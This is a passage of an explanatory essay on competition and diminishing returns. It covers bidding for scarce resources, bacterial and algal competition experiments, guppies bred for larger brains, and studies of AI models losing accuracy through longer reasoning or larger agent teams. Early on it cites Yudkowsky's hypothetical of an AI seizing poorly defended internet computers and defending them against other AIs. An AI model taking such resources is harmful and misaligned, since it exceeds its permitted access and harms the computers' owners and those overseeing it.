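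B can grow without having to beat A at anything A does. This can happen when B uses resources that are of no use to A. The transworm, for example, could crawl to other heaps for food that ordinary worms would not have eaten anyway. It can also happen when A's market fills up, as it did for the system that translated menus, and A's owner has nothing worthwhile to reinvest in.

Finally, B may gain an advantage by reaching a certain size first. If A and B start at the same size and grow at 5% and 12% a year, B doubles in about six years and A in about fourteen. If a town gives its only operating licence to the first company to double, B gets the licence even if A would have made better use of it. Hanson lists a similar case among the things that help the best competitor pull away from the rest. When a resource is worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it, whoever seizes it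 first gains a further advantage. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

Hanson also lists things that keep competitors close together, such as copying one another, selling one another parts, or settling into different niches where all of them survive. He thinks copying is the main reason winners dominated less in farming and industry than in the early history of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other on Earth. If B can copy A's methods, its return rises towards 20% and its old inefficiency stops mattering. Hoffman similarly expects no single winner if AI projects share or license their software, because anyone could then assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable. If projects keep their software secret, the leader may get far ahead.

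### When a rival raises the price

So far, A and B could buy as much of the resource as they liked at a fixed price. Now suppose only 1,000 units exist and users rent them by the year. The rent starts at 1 per unit. A turns each unit into output worth 1.20 and B into output worth 1.12, so their returns are still 20% and 12%. Once they want more than 1,000 units between them, they have to bid against each other.

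| Rent per unit | A's net return | B's net return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 20% | 12% |
| 1.06 | 13% | 6% |
| 1.12 | 7% | 0% |
| 1.15 | 4% | −3% |
| 1.20 | 0% | −7% |

At prices between 1.12 and 1.20, A makes a profit and B makes a loss. B works as well as before and its gross return is still positive, but its net return has turned negative because a rival can afford to pay more. This is a serious problem for Crawlviati's condition, because B can't ensure that its own returns stay positive. It also strengthens the copying argument, because every unit B uses is now unavailable to a copy of A.

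If A starts with 100 units and B with 10, and both reinvest everything, the 1,000 units run out after about 11 years. B has grown almost fourfold by then but holds only 4% of them. If A's owner reinvests only a quarter, the units last about 32 years and B holds roughly half. B could still lose the units it rents, because A's owner can offer 1.15 for them at any time.

B is safer if its owner bought the units outright while they were cheap. But the owner could then rent them to A for 1.15 a year, while B makes only 1.12 with them, so the owner would earn more by switching B off, even though B's early growth had made the owner rich. An owner might still refuse to rent to A in order to limit A's growth. In that case, the owner has a reason to seize resources early that is unrelated to how well B uses them.

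A's advantage doesn't guarantee A a profit, either. If several companies run systems as good as A, they will bid the rent up to 1.20, and the resource's owners will get the whole gain. A will also take every unit only if the last is worth as much to it as the first. If A's 600th unit brings in only 1.12, A has no reason to outbid B for the other 400. Who gets a unit therefore depends on the marginal return on that unit, not on each system's average return.

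How long B struggles to pay the rent depends on how quickly suppliers can produce more of the resource. If the high rent leads them to add 1,000 units within a year, the rent may fall back before B runs out of money. If new supply takes ten years, B needs a rich owner or a way of using the resource that A doesn't have.

### Bacteria that waste sugar

Microbes compete for scarce food too, and biologists can study this competition in a flask. Cells break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of what they do. Many can use either an efficient process, which makes more ATP from each sugar molecule, or a less efficient one, which makes ATP faster.

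Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, used simulations and biochemical evidence to argue that when cells share their food, fast but wasteful cells may outcompete efficient ones, even though the population would get more out of the food if every cell were efficient. They described efficiency as a form of cooperation, because any other cell can eat the sugar that one cell saves. Efficiency might evolve where cells live apart and each keeps what it saves.

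*Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015) describes a 2013 experiment in which Herwig Bachmann's team tested this with *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that lives on plants and in milk. The team put single cells into water droplets surrounded by oil, so that each cell and its descendants had their own supply of sugar. When the sugar was gone, the researchers merged the droplets, mixed and diluted the cells, and started again with new droplets. After many rounds they had more efficient mutants, which made about 3 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, compared with about 2 for their ancestors, but grew more slowly. A single mutation in the main glucose transporter had slowed their intake of sugar.

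The team then grew the efficient mutants in ordinary flasks, where all the cells shared the same sugar. Fast-growing, wasteful cells soon emerged that had switched back to the old way of making ATP. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* describes other droplet experiments, in which a normal strain competed with an efficient one that lacked one enzyme. The efficient strain became more common with each transfer.

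An example with invented numbers shows why the flask and the droplets favour different cells. Suppose a droplet has enough sugar for 40 wasteful cells or 60 thrifty ones. If the strains start in equal numbers, there are 1.5 thrifty cells for each wasteful one after one round and 7.6 after five. In a flask containing both strains, suppose the wasteful cells double every hour and the thrifty ones every 75 minutes. If the sugar lasts ten hours, the wasteful cells double ten times and the thrifty ones eight times, so there are four wasteful cells for each thrifty one. After five rounds, there are about a thousand wasteful cells for each thrifty one.

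The winners in the flask leave the population smaller, because sugar that could have fed 60 efficient cells now feeds 40 inefficient ones. *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016) describes an even worse outcome among bacteria that release substances to break down food outside the cell. Cells that make none of these substances can live off the others and take over, and the population may then grow more slowly and also get less out of its food. The paper also notes that droplets favour efficient cells only if the experimenter waits for the slow cells to finish their sugar before starting the next round. Otherwise, speed counts as well.

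This is good evidence that a less efficient competitor can displace a more efficient one, because the researchers changed how the cells got their food and this changed which cells won. But the bacteria got their sugar free, whereas a company has to pay for the computers it rents, even if it wastes them. A company that uses fewer computers keeps the money it saves, just as a cell in a droplet keeps its sugar. The flask is a better model for things that competitors can take without paying, such as fish in the open sea or Yudkowsky's poorly defended computers.

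### Waste that isn't wasted

A later experiment with *E. coli* gave a different result. These bacteria also waste some of their glucose by turning it into acetate and releasing it, even when there is enough oxygen to burn the glucose completely. *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* (Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues, 2021) describes growing them in droplets for 53 rounds. This did not reduce the waste, although the researchers had expected private food supplies to stop it.

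They tested 90 of the evolved colonies and studied one strain, IR1, in detail. It released about as much acetate per unit of glucose as its ancestor. After another 25 rounds, all 15 strains they examined still made acetate. IR1 had improved in other ways. Its cells were 11% smaller and 23% more numerous. It also grew 39% faster on glucose, partly because a mutation had repaired a defect in the laboratory strain.

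The explanation is that *E. coli* eats its acetate once the glucose is gone, which *L. lactis* can't do with its own waste. The acetate that looks like waste during the first few hours is therefore partly stored food. *E. coli* cells also shrink while they live on acetate, so the same amount of food makes more of them. In the researchers' mathematical model, a cell that first turns some of its glucose into acetate does better than one that burns it all immediately.

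Whether a competitor is inefficient can depend on how long one measures it and which resources one counts. Bachmann and colleagues report that when *E. coli* has plenty of sugar, the method of making energy that uses sugar more efficiently requires more protein than the wasteful method. Making protein takes a lot of a cell's resources, so a fast-growing cell may waste sugar to save protein. When researchers forced *E. coli* to make a useless protein, the cells began releasing acetate, a by-product of the wasteful method, at lower growth rates than usual. Saving protein may not be why wasteful *L. lactis* cells win, however, because the amounts of many of their food-processing proteins hardly change with how fast the cells are working.

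Being ready for change can also look like waste. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* describes a comparison of 18 yeast strains, some of which took much longer than others to switch to a new sugar. The quick switchers made enzymes they didn't yet need, which slowed their growth on the sugar they had. Suppose a specialist doubles every hour but needs five hours to adjust to each new food, while a generalist doubles every 75 minutes and adjusts immediately. If the food changes every 10 hours, the specialist doubles five times between changes and the generalist eight times. If it changes every 50 hours, the specialist doubles 45 times and the generalist 40. The generalist is less efficient while the food stays the same, but it outgrows the specialist if the food changes more often than every 25 hours.

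### Living on less

Another kind of experiment keeps food permanently scarce. A *chemostat* is a stirred vessel into which fresh liquid flows at a steady rate, while liquid flows out at the same rate and carries cells with it. A species survives only if it grows at least as fast as the outflow removes it.

How fast it grows depends on how much food is in the liquid. A common formula for this is μ = mR/(K + R), where μ is the growth rate, R is the concentration of food, m is the fastest the species can grow and K is the concentration at which it grows half as fast as that. If the outflow removes a fraction D of the cells every hour, the species breaks even when μ equals D, which happens at

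R* = DK/(m − D)

A species multiplies and eats the food down when the food level is above its R*, and dies out if the level stays below it. If a species with a lower R* arrives, it keeps multiplying until the food is too scarce for the others. The ecologist David Tilman made this into a general rule that when species compete for one limiting resource, the one that can survive on the lowest level of it wins.

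A species with a low break-even level, or R*, is like a company that can pay a high rent in the earlier example. As it grows, it reduces the resource to a concentration too low for its competitors. The number of cells a species makes from each gram of food doesn't appear in the formula and matters only through its effect on growth. Bachmann and colleagues note that a mutant that can grow fast enough to offset the outflow at a lower food concentration wins even if it uses food less efficiently.

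The table compares two invented species. The "sprinter" has a maximum growth rate of 1.0 per hour and a K of 4. The "scavenger" has a maximum growth rate of 0.6 per hour and a K of 1.

| Fraction removed per hour | Sprinter's R* | Scavenger's R* | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Scavenger |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Scavenger |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | Scavenger |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Sprinter |
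| 0.6 | 6.0 | Can't survive | Sprinter |

Being able to live on very little food is an advantage when the flow is slow. At faster flows, every species needs plenty of food to keep up, and maximum growth rate matters more. Real yeast behaves similarly. At low flow rates it burns its sugar completely, and as the flow increases it gradually shifts to fermentation, which is faster but gets less energy from each molecule.

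*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* tested Tilman's rule directly by measuring how two algae, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*, grew on silicate at temperatures from 8 to 24°C. From these measurements, the researchers predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. Both predictions were correct. At 20°C, the two needed about the same amount of silicate, but *Synedra* won whatever the starting conditions. The results strongly support the rule because the predictions were based on how each species grew. They also show that a few degrees can change which species is the better competitor.

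Evolution in chemostats tends to go the way the rule predicts. In one experiment, yeast grown on scarce glucose for 200 generations left less and less of it in the liquid. But more than one type can sometimes survive. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* also discusses a model in which fast types use up the food, which gives efficient types an advantage. In this model, the food recovers as the efficient types spread, and the fast types do well again. Whether the two coexist depends on how often mutations occur and on the trade-offs each type faces.

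For AI, the closest counterpart to the outflow is probably how quickly systems become obsolete. An owner who has to replace a system every few months needs quick returns, while one who can run it for ten years can accept small ones. The comparison is limited because a chemostat has one scarce food and no money, and algae can't look for a substitute for silicate.

### The most power

The *maximum power principle* can favour a less efficient competitor. It builds on the biologist Alfred Lotka's 1922 argument that natural selection favours organisms that are good at harnessing the available energy. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton restated the idea in 1955 in terms of power, the useful energy a system gets per unit of time. They proposed that systems develop towards the efficiency that gives them the most power, which may be well below the highest efficiency they could reach.

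Chemistry gives a reason to expect this. If a cell captured all the energy in its sugar as ATP, there would be none left to drive the reaction forward. Suppose, as the simplest case, that the reaction's speed is proportional to the fraction of the energy that the cell doesn't capture. A cell that captures a fraction e then gets power in proportion to e(1 − e), which is highest at e = 0.5. It gets 2.8 times as much power as a cell that captures 90%, and uses sugar five times as fast. (Real cells make ATP in only a few of their many reactions, so this is a reason to look for the trade-off and doesn't prove that it exists.)

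Now suppose the cell uses energy to obtain its sugar, and that each unit of sugar takes a fraction c of the energy it contains. The net gain is then (e − c)(1 − e), which is largest when the efficiency e is (1 + c)/2.

| Cost of sugar (c) | Best efficiency | Gain at the best efficiency | Gain at 50% efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.01 | −0.15 |

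Crawlviati and the defenders of efficiency could both accept that a design ideal for free sugar loses money when sugar is expensive. How efficient a competitor needs to be depends on what its resources cost, and that cost rises as competitors grow.

Tilman's R\* rule and the maximum power principle don't always favour the same species. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, note that the R\* rule prevails in simple models and has a lot of experimental support, but that nearly all of this support comes from bacteria, plankton and other microbes. They modelled trees that divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood while competing for nutrients and light.

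The model trees that could survive on the least nutrient put the most into their roots, while trees with a different strategy took in the most energy. The trees that drove out the rest followed neither strategy. A likely reason is that a tree with excellent roots can still be shaded by its neighbour. When two resources are scarce, being the best at using one isn't enough, and a trunk that looks like a waste of nutrients may be what gets a tree to the light. This result comes from a model and wasn't tested in a forest, so it mainly gives a reason to doubt that a rule that works for algae will also work for competitors with more ways to use the resources they take in.

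### What markets select

Companies can vary even more things than trees can, including their prices. On Alchian's account, they survive by making a profit, and producing more from the same inputs is only one way to do that. This is hard to test with revenue figures alone, because revenue per unit of input, a common measure of productivity, depends on both how much a factory makes and what it charges.

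Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could see each producer's quantities and prices separately. Producers who made more goods from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, while those who took in more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge higher ones.

Three imaginary box factories show why this matters. Each spends $100 on inputs.

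| Factory | Boxes made | Price per box | Revenue | Profit | Profit if all prices fall by 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient | 120 | $0.90 | $108 | $8 | −$2.80 |
| Ordinary | 100 | $1.05 | $105 | $5 | −$5.50 |
| Popular | 100 | $1.15 | $115 | $15 | $3.50 |

The efficient factory makes 20% more boxes than the ordinary one but takes in only 3% more money, because it passes most of its advantage on to customers through lower prices. Someone who looked only at revenue would think it barely more productive, and would think the popular factory the most productive of the three, although it makes no more boxes than the ordinary one. If prices fall, the popular factory is the only one that still covers its costs.

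Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and customer demand affect a producer's survival separately. Efficient producers charge less, so the two effects partly mask each other in revenue figures, and earlier research understated both. A less efficient producer can therefore outlast a more efficient one if customers are willing to pay more for what it makes.

This evidence is about which producers stay in business, and it doesn't show that the survivors grow fastest. It also covers only industries where it makes sense to count units of output. Counting is harder for AI, since a stronger model's answer may be a different product from a weaker model's. Like the popular factory, a more capable but less efficient AI could stay in business for as long as customers pay extra for it, but it would lose that protection once a cheaper rival could do the same work.

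## Where returns to more intelligence turn negative

A rival can push a system's net return below zero by bidding up the price of the resources the system uses. Extra intelligence can also stop yielding a net benefit without a rival. A larger brain takes energy from the rest of the body, a longer chain of reasoning can lead away from a correct answer, and a larger team spends more of its effort coordinating. Only the AI experiments include clear cases in which total output falls.

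### Why evolution enlarged an expensive organ

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which Yudkowsky treats as evidence about the returns to intelligence. A body can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else, and all of these uses affect how many descendants it leaves. If an extra unit of energy increased that number more in the immune system than in the brain, mutations that moved energy to the immune system would spread. Each further unit used there would then add less, until an extra unit had the same effect in either place.

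Suppose an animal has 100 units of energy, of which x go to its brain, and its number of descendants is proportional to 4√x + 8√(100 − x).

| Energy for the brain | Brain's contribution | Rest of the body's contribution | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12.6 | 75.9 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 71.6 | 89.4 |
| 30 | 21.9 | 66.9 | 88.8 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 56.6 | 84.9 |

The best brain uses 20 units of energy. The gross return is still positive at that point, since a larger brain would contribute more. But going from 20 units to 30 adds 4.0 through the brain and loses 4.6 by taking energy from other uses, so the net return is negative. So if a species' brain has stopped growing, it doesn't follow that a larger brain would think any worse.

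Yudkowsky then imagines a mutation that lets an animal's brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If the animal can already outwit the deer it hunts, more thinking gains it nothing, and its brain should shrink. He compares this to fitting efficient bulbs in a room that is already bright enough.

The brain could also shrink if enlarging one part of it took a great deal of resources. Yudkowsky's example is a meal that needs a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes 1 unit of effort to make, while the first hot dog takes 1, the second 2, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. A machine that makes buns without any effort saves 9 units, but ten hot dogs take 55, so 54 units still aren't enough for a tenth meal.

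Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and a human brain is now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. In the example above, a design that does four times as much work per unit of energy raises the best brain size from 20 units to 50.

If the brain's contribution rose with the logarithm of the work it did, as in the "intelligence fizzle", a better design would add the same amount at every brain size, so the best size would not change. The growth of human brains is therefore evidence against returns that diminish that quickly, if better design caused the growth. Richer food or tougher competition could also have made a larger brain worth having.

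Yudkowsky qualifies this inference himself. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in design, so the fourfold growth is weak evidence of what size alone achieves. Brains may also have stopped growing because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, though there was probably some room left. Some people have unusually large heads without having harmed their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that there has been no strong recent pressure for larger brains, and that returns may even have levelled off enough for better design to start shrinking them.

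That levelling off could mean that extra brain tissue adds little to thinking, or that extra thinking adds little to the number of children a person has. The second explanation wouldn't apply to an AI whose owner sells its thinking and buys computers with the proceeds.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen uses neuron counts to illustrate how far returns can diminish without turning negative. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. It is hard to argue that a mouse is 284 times as clever as a fly, or that a cat is as good at catching mice as having eleven times their neurons would suggest. Yet humans, who have 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have been to the Moon.

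These examples are only illustrative, because no scale exists on which one animal could be 284 times as clever as another. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, which Branwen attributes partly to their body size. The list also includes only species whose brains were a net benefit, so it can't show how often a larger brain was not.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments can measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of a larger brain. In 2011 the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his team began breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body length. The researchers had to dissect a fish to measure its brain, so they let each pair breed first and then chose which offspring to keep based on the parents' brains. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the two groups.

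Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that large-brained female fish learned better, but that large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. To test learning, the researchers placed a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and put food beside one of them. They later showed the cards without food and noted which way each fish swam first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often.

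The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that the large-brained fish might have liked a particular number of symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food and had all eaten every day. They had also tested untrained fish from the same populations and found no clear difference in preference between the groups. These are good answers to both objections, though they don't show that larger brains help with every kind of learning.

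Later tests gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no such advantage for large-brained females in a test where the rewarded choice kept switching, although by then the two groups' brains differed in size by about 15%.

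Learning matters to evolution only if it helps fish survive or breed. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and later added a predatory pike cichlid (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*). After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females had survived, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38% and 40%, too close to count as a difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may find them more easily.

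The females' chance of survival rose by 15% in relative terms. If only survivors breed, that makes up for having up to 13% fewer offspring. The researchers gave the fish nearly as much food as they could eat, so the experiment probably understates the disadvantage of a large brain when food is short.

The drawbacks of a larger brain are easier to see without predators. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) found that large-brained guppies of both sexes lived 22% shorter lives in safe conditions. *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* (Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn, 2016) tested how strongly fish rejected scales transplanted from other fish. Large-brained fish had a weaker innate response, the body's immediate defence, but their slower, adaptive response was unimpaired. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*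 found that large-brained females also grew more slowly when young.

A larger brain therefore seems to have a positive gross return in some learning tasks, but its net return depends on where the fish lives. That return may be positive for a female in a stream full of predators and negative for the same female in a safe tank. None of these experiments counted descendants in a wild river, where fish face predators and hunger together, so they don't show which brain size is best there.

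### Losing a right answer by thinking longer

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often make them reason for longer. Longer reasoning usually helps with hard problems. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where it makes answers worse. In one task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, is given some irrelevant statistics, and must then say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

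DeepSeek R1 had a much larger drop on questions with five distracting statements. Across five sampled answers to each question, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest to 30% for the longest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused. When the researchers asked for a particular amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way. The evidence on Claude Opus 4 is better because its accuracy fell in both set-ups.

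Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but as some models reasoned for longer, they put more weight on sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Showing the models 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades largely fixed this, so the extra reasoning was harmful mainly when a model had no examples to check its guesses against.

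Results on logic puzzles were less consistent. As the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. Without a set amount, the models' longest answers were less accurate, and often tested one hypothesis after another or rechecked sound deductions. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy. The experiments show that the gross return on reasoning can be negative, but not how common this is, because the researchers designed the tasks to bring it out.

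*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks "flips", where more reasoning changes a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. A little algebra shows why the balance between them can change. Suppose a model's current answer is right with probability q. Another stretch of reasoning fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − q)f − qs

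which is positive only if q is below f/(f + s). If f is 20% and s is 5%, the threshold is 80%. A model that is right 60% of the time gains 5 percentage points from the extra reasoning, while one that is right 90% of the time loses 2.5. The reasoning is equally good in both cases, but the second model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) examined when models lose right answers by cutting off their reasoning after each step and making them answer immediately. It tested open models, mostly on questions about images. Stopping each model at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, more than the models had gained from being trained to reason.

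This overstates what a real stopping rule could achieve, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. A model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because models lost a right answer on 24% of questions where they had to write their own answer, compared with 11% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier.

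The same experiments also show that reasoning is still worthwhile overall. On one set of visual maths problems, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% without reasoning, 52.8% with its usual reasoning and 68.5% when stopped at the first correct answer. Reasoning doubled its score, even though the later steps lowered it. A user who compared only the first two scores would see a large gain and might have the model reason for even longer.

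Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the effect of lucky guesses by sampling 16 answers at every stopping point. Across six open models, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 points below the peak. Some of that gap is still due to chance, because picking the best of many stopping points favours those with lucky sets of answers. For example, a model that is right half the time will get at least 10 answers right in about 23% of sets of 16.

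The losses took different forms on different tests:

| Test | Reasoning after the peak | Accuracy lost after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School competition maths (MATH500) | 79% | 1.8 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 61% | 17.0 points |

On the maths problems, most of the reasoning after the peak added little but cost, so the main problem was a negative net return. On the science questions, the gross return was clearly negative too. Neither of these 2026 papers tested the leading commercial models, where better training may have reduced the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* found that even between two models of the same size, one kept gaining from extra reasoning longer than the other.

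### When more agents get less done

A developer can also spend extra computing power on more agents instead of longer reasoning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In others they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent.

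| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

(The changes are relative, so +81% in finance means a rise from 35% to 63%.)

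Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study the news while others read company filings or look at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a series of steps that each depend on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although a single agent could see both immediately. Only the third agent's work was necessary.

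Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less to work with. Total output fell in Minecraft, so the gross return on additional agents was negative there. But this doesn't show that more computing power would have had a negative return, because a developer who added agents would normally give them their own budget.

Kim and colleagues found that using a team of agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A possible reason is that a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for the other agents to fix. By the algebra of flips, the threshold would be 45% if the other agents were about 1.2 times as likely to spoil a right result as to fix a wrong one. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, since in office work a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and the best kind of team still did slightly better.

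### Messages and mistakes

If every agent may talk to every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four agents have 6 pairs, eight have 28 and 32 have 496. Not every pair will exchange messages, but the amount of discussion still grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

At this rate, doubling a large team more than triples the number of turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the formula predicts 157 for a team of ten. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That allows about 670 tokens per turn for one agent but only about 30 for each turn in the team of ten, which is barely enough for a sentence or two. (The experiments stopped at nine agents, and the formula may not hold for much larger teams.)

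Mistakes can also spread. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each makes a mistake 5% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The job then fails about 40% of the time, or about 10% if a checker catches 80% of the mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves more generally that a team of n agents without a checker fails at most n times as often as one agent.

It compares this result with figures from Kim and colleagues, who report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The 17.2 can't be the quantity in the theorem, which limits the increase to the number of agents, and that number never exceeded nine. It is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams of separate agents failed only 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63% of tasks compared with 53%.

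Kim and colleagues found that this measure of error growth didn't reliably predict performance on its own after they accounted for other differences between the teams. The extra work of coordination explained more of the variation in performance, especially on tasks that required many different tools. The evidence that teams waste effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that they multiply mistakes.

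*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) studies larger teams, using between 1 and 32 agents to build web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's classic book on why adding people to a software project can slow it down. The total number of tokens rose throughout as agents were added, while the number per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Beyond eight, each additional agent therefore increased the total by more than the previous average per agent.

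Eight may not be the best team size, because the measurements cover what the teams spent but not how the quality of their work changed as they grew. A ninth agent could still be worth adding. An agent that did nothing would also lower the average.

A coordinator can limit communication between agents. If 31 agents talk only to a coordinator, there are 31 lines of communication, instead of the 496 there would be if all 32 talked to each other. Wu and colleagues tested a design like this, with specialised agents and limited contact between them. It produced work of competitive quality for a similar number of tokens, but took longer, presumably because so much had to pass through one agent.

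Much larger teams could still be worthwhile when the work suits them. Suppose dozens of agents are writing a computer-checked proof of a hard theorem. The proof breaks into many smaller statements. An agent can use a statement another agent has proved without knowing how it was proved, which saves a lot of discussion. The computer also checks every step, so a faulty proof doesn't get passed on.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested work of this kind, so their results don't establish a general limit of eight or nine agents. The 45% threshold also doesn't necessarily mean teams will become obsolete as models improve. Better models can do more of today's tasks alone, but they may also make it possible to take on jobs too big for one agent to finish quickly.

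### Knowing when to stop

A system that can leave resources unused never has to accept a negative gross return. The snowboard maker can send the eleventh worker home, and an AI developer can switch off the ninth agent. Output then levels off instead of falling. A system can avoid negative net returns in the same way, but this creates a problem for Crawlviati's argument, because a transworm that stops growing at the right size keeps its gains but can no longer outgrow others by adding neurons.

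To stop at the right time, a system has to know something about the next step. In the algebra of flips, it needs the probability that its current answer is right and the chances that more reasoning will fix or spoil it. If a right answer is worth V and the next stretch of reasoning costs c, it should continue only while

V × [(1 − q)f − qs] > c

The model that was right 60% of the time gained 5 percentage points of accuracy from the next stretch. If a right answer is worth $1, that stretch justifies spending up to 5 cents, or less if the same computing power could earn more on another question.

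Models often estimate these probabilities poorly. The gains that Caldarella and colleagues calculated depend on knowing the right answer in advance. In their tests, ordinary early stopping removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but didn't reduce the number of right answers lost. A rule that stops when a model seems settled can save money and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones the model is confident about.

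It also matters when a system decides how much to reason. Guan and colleagues compared rules that decide beforehand whether to reason at all, rules that set a limit for each question, and rules that can stop at any point. With perfect information, the more flexible rules did at least as well at every budget. All the published methods they tested did worse than these ideal rules. Deciding in advance is hard because the share of reasoning that came after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question.

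Knowing when to stop is much easier when something outside the model can check the answer. A programmer can stop an agent once its code passes a thorough set of tests, and a formal proof is finished once a proof checker verifies it. A medical opinion or a business plan may have no such check until long after the decision.

For teams, Kim and colleagues offer a rule based on measurable features such as the number of tools a task requires and how well a single agent does on it. The rule picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out test cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in actual success rates. A developer could therefore use it to choose between a team and a single agent, but would have trouble working out whether the gain was worth the money. Using the rule also requires running a single agent on enough similar tasks to know its success rate.

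Natural selection works without such estimates. Guppies whose brains are too large for their stream leave fewer descendants, so over many generations brain size settles near the best value. Developers can copy this by trying several team sizes and keeping the best, but they pay for every failed trial and may have to start again with each new model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated one another.

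## Whether gains in AI capability now pay for the resources they use

Developers try both larger models and larger teams of agents, but trying a larger model costs much more. They can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text. They have far more trouble forecasting what customers will pay for the improvement, and the net return depends on that.

### A million times more compute

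A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does this. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to training compute. The simplest version is

L ∝ C^(−κ)

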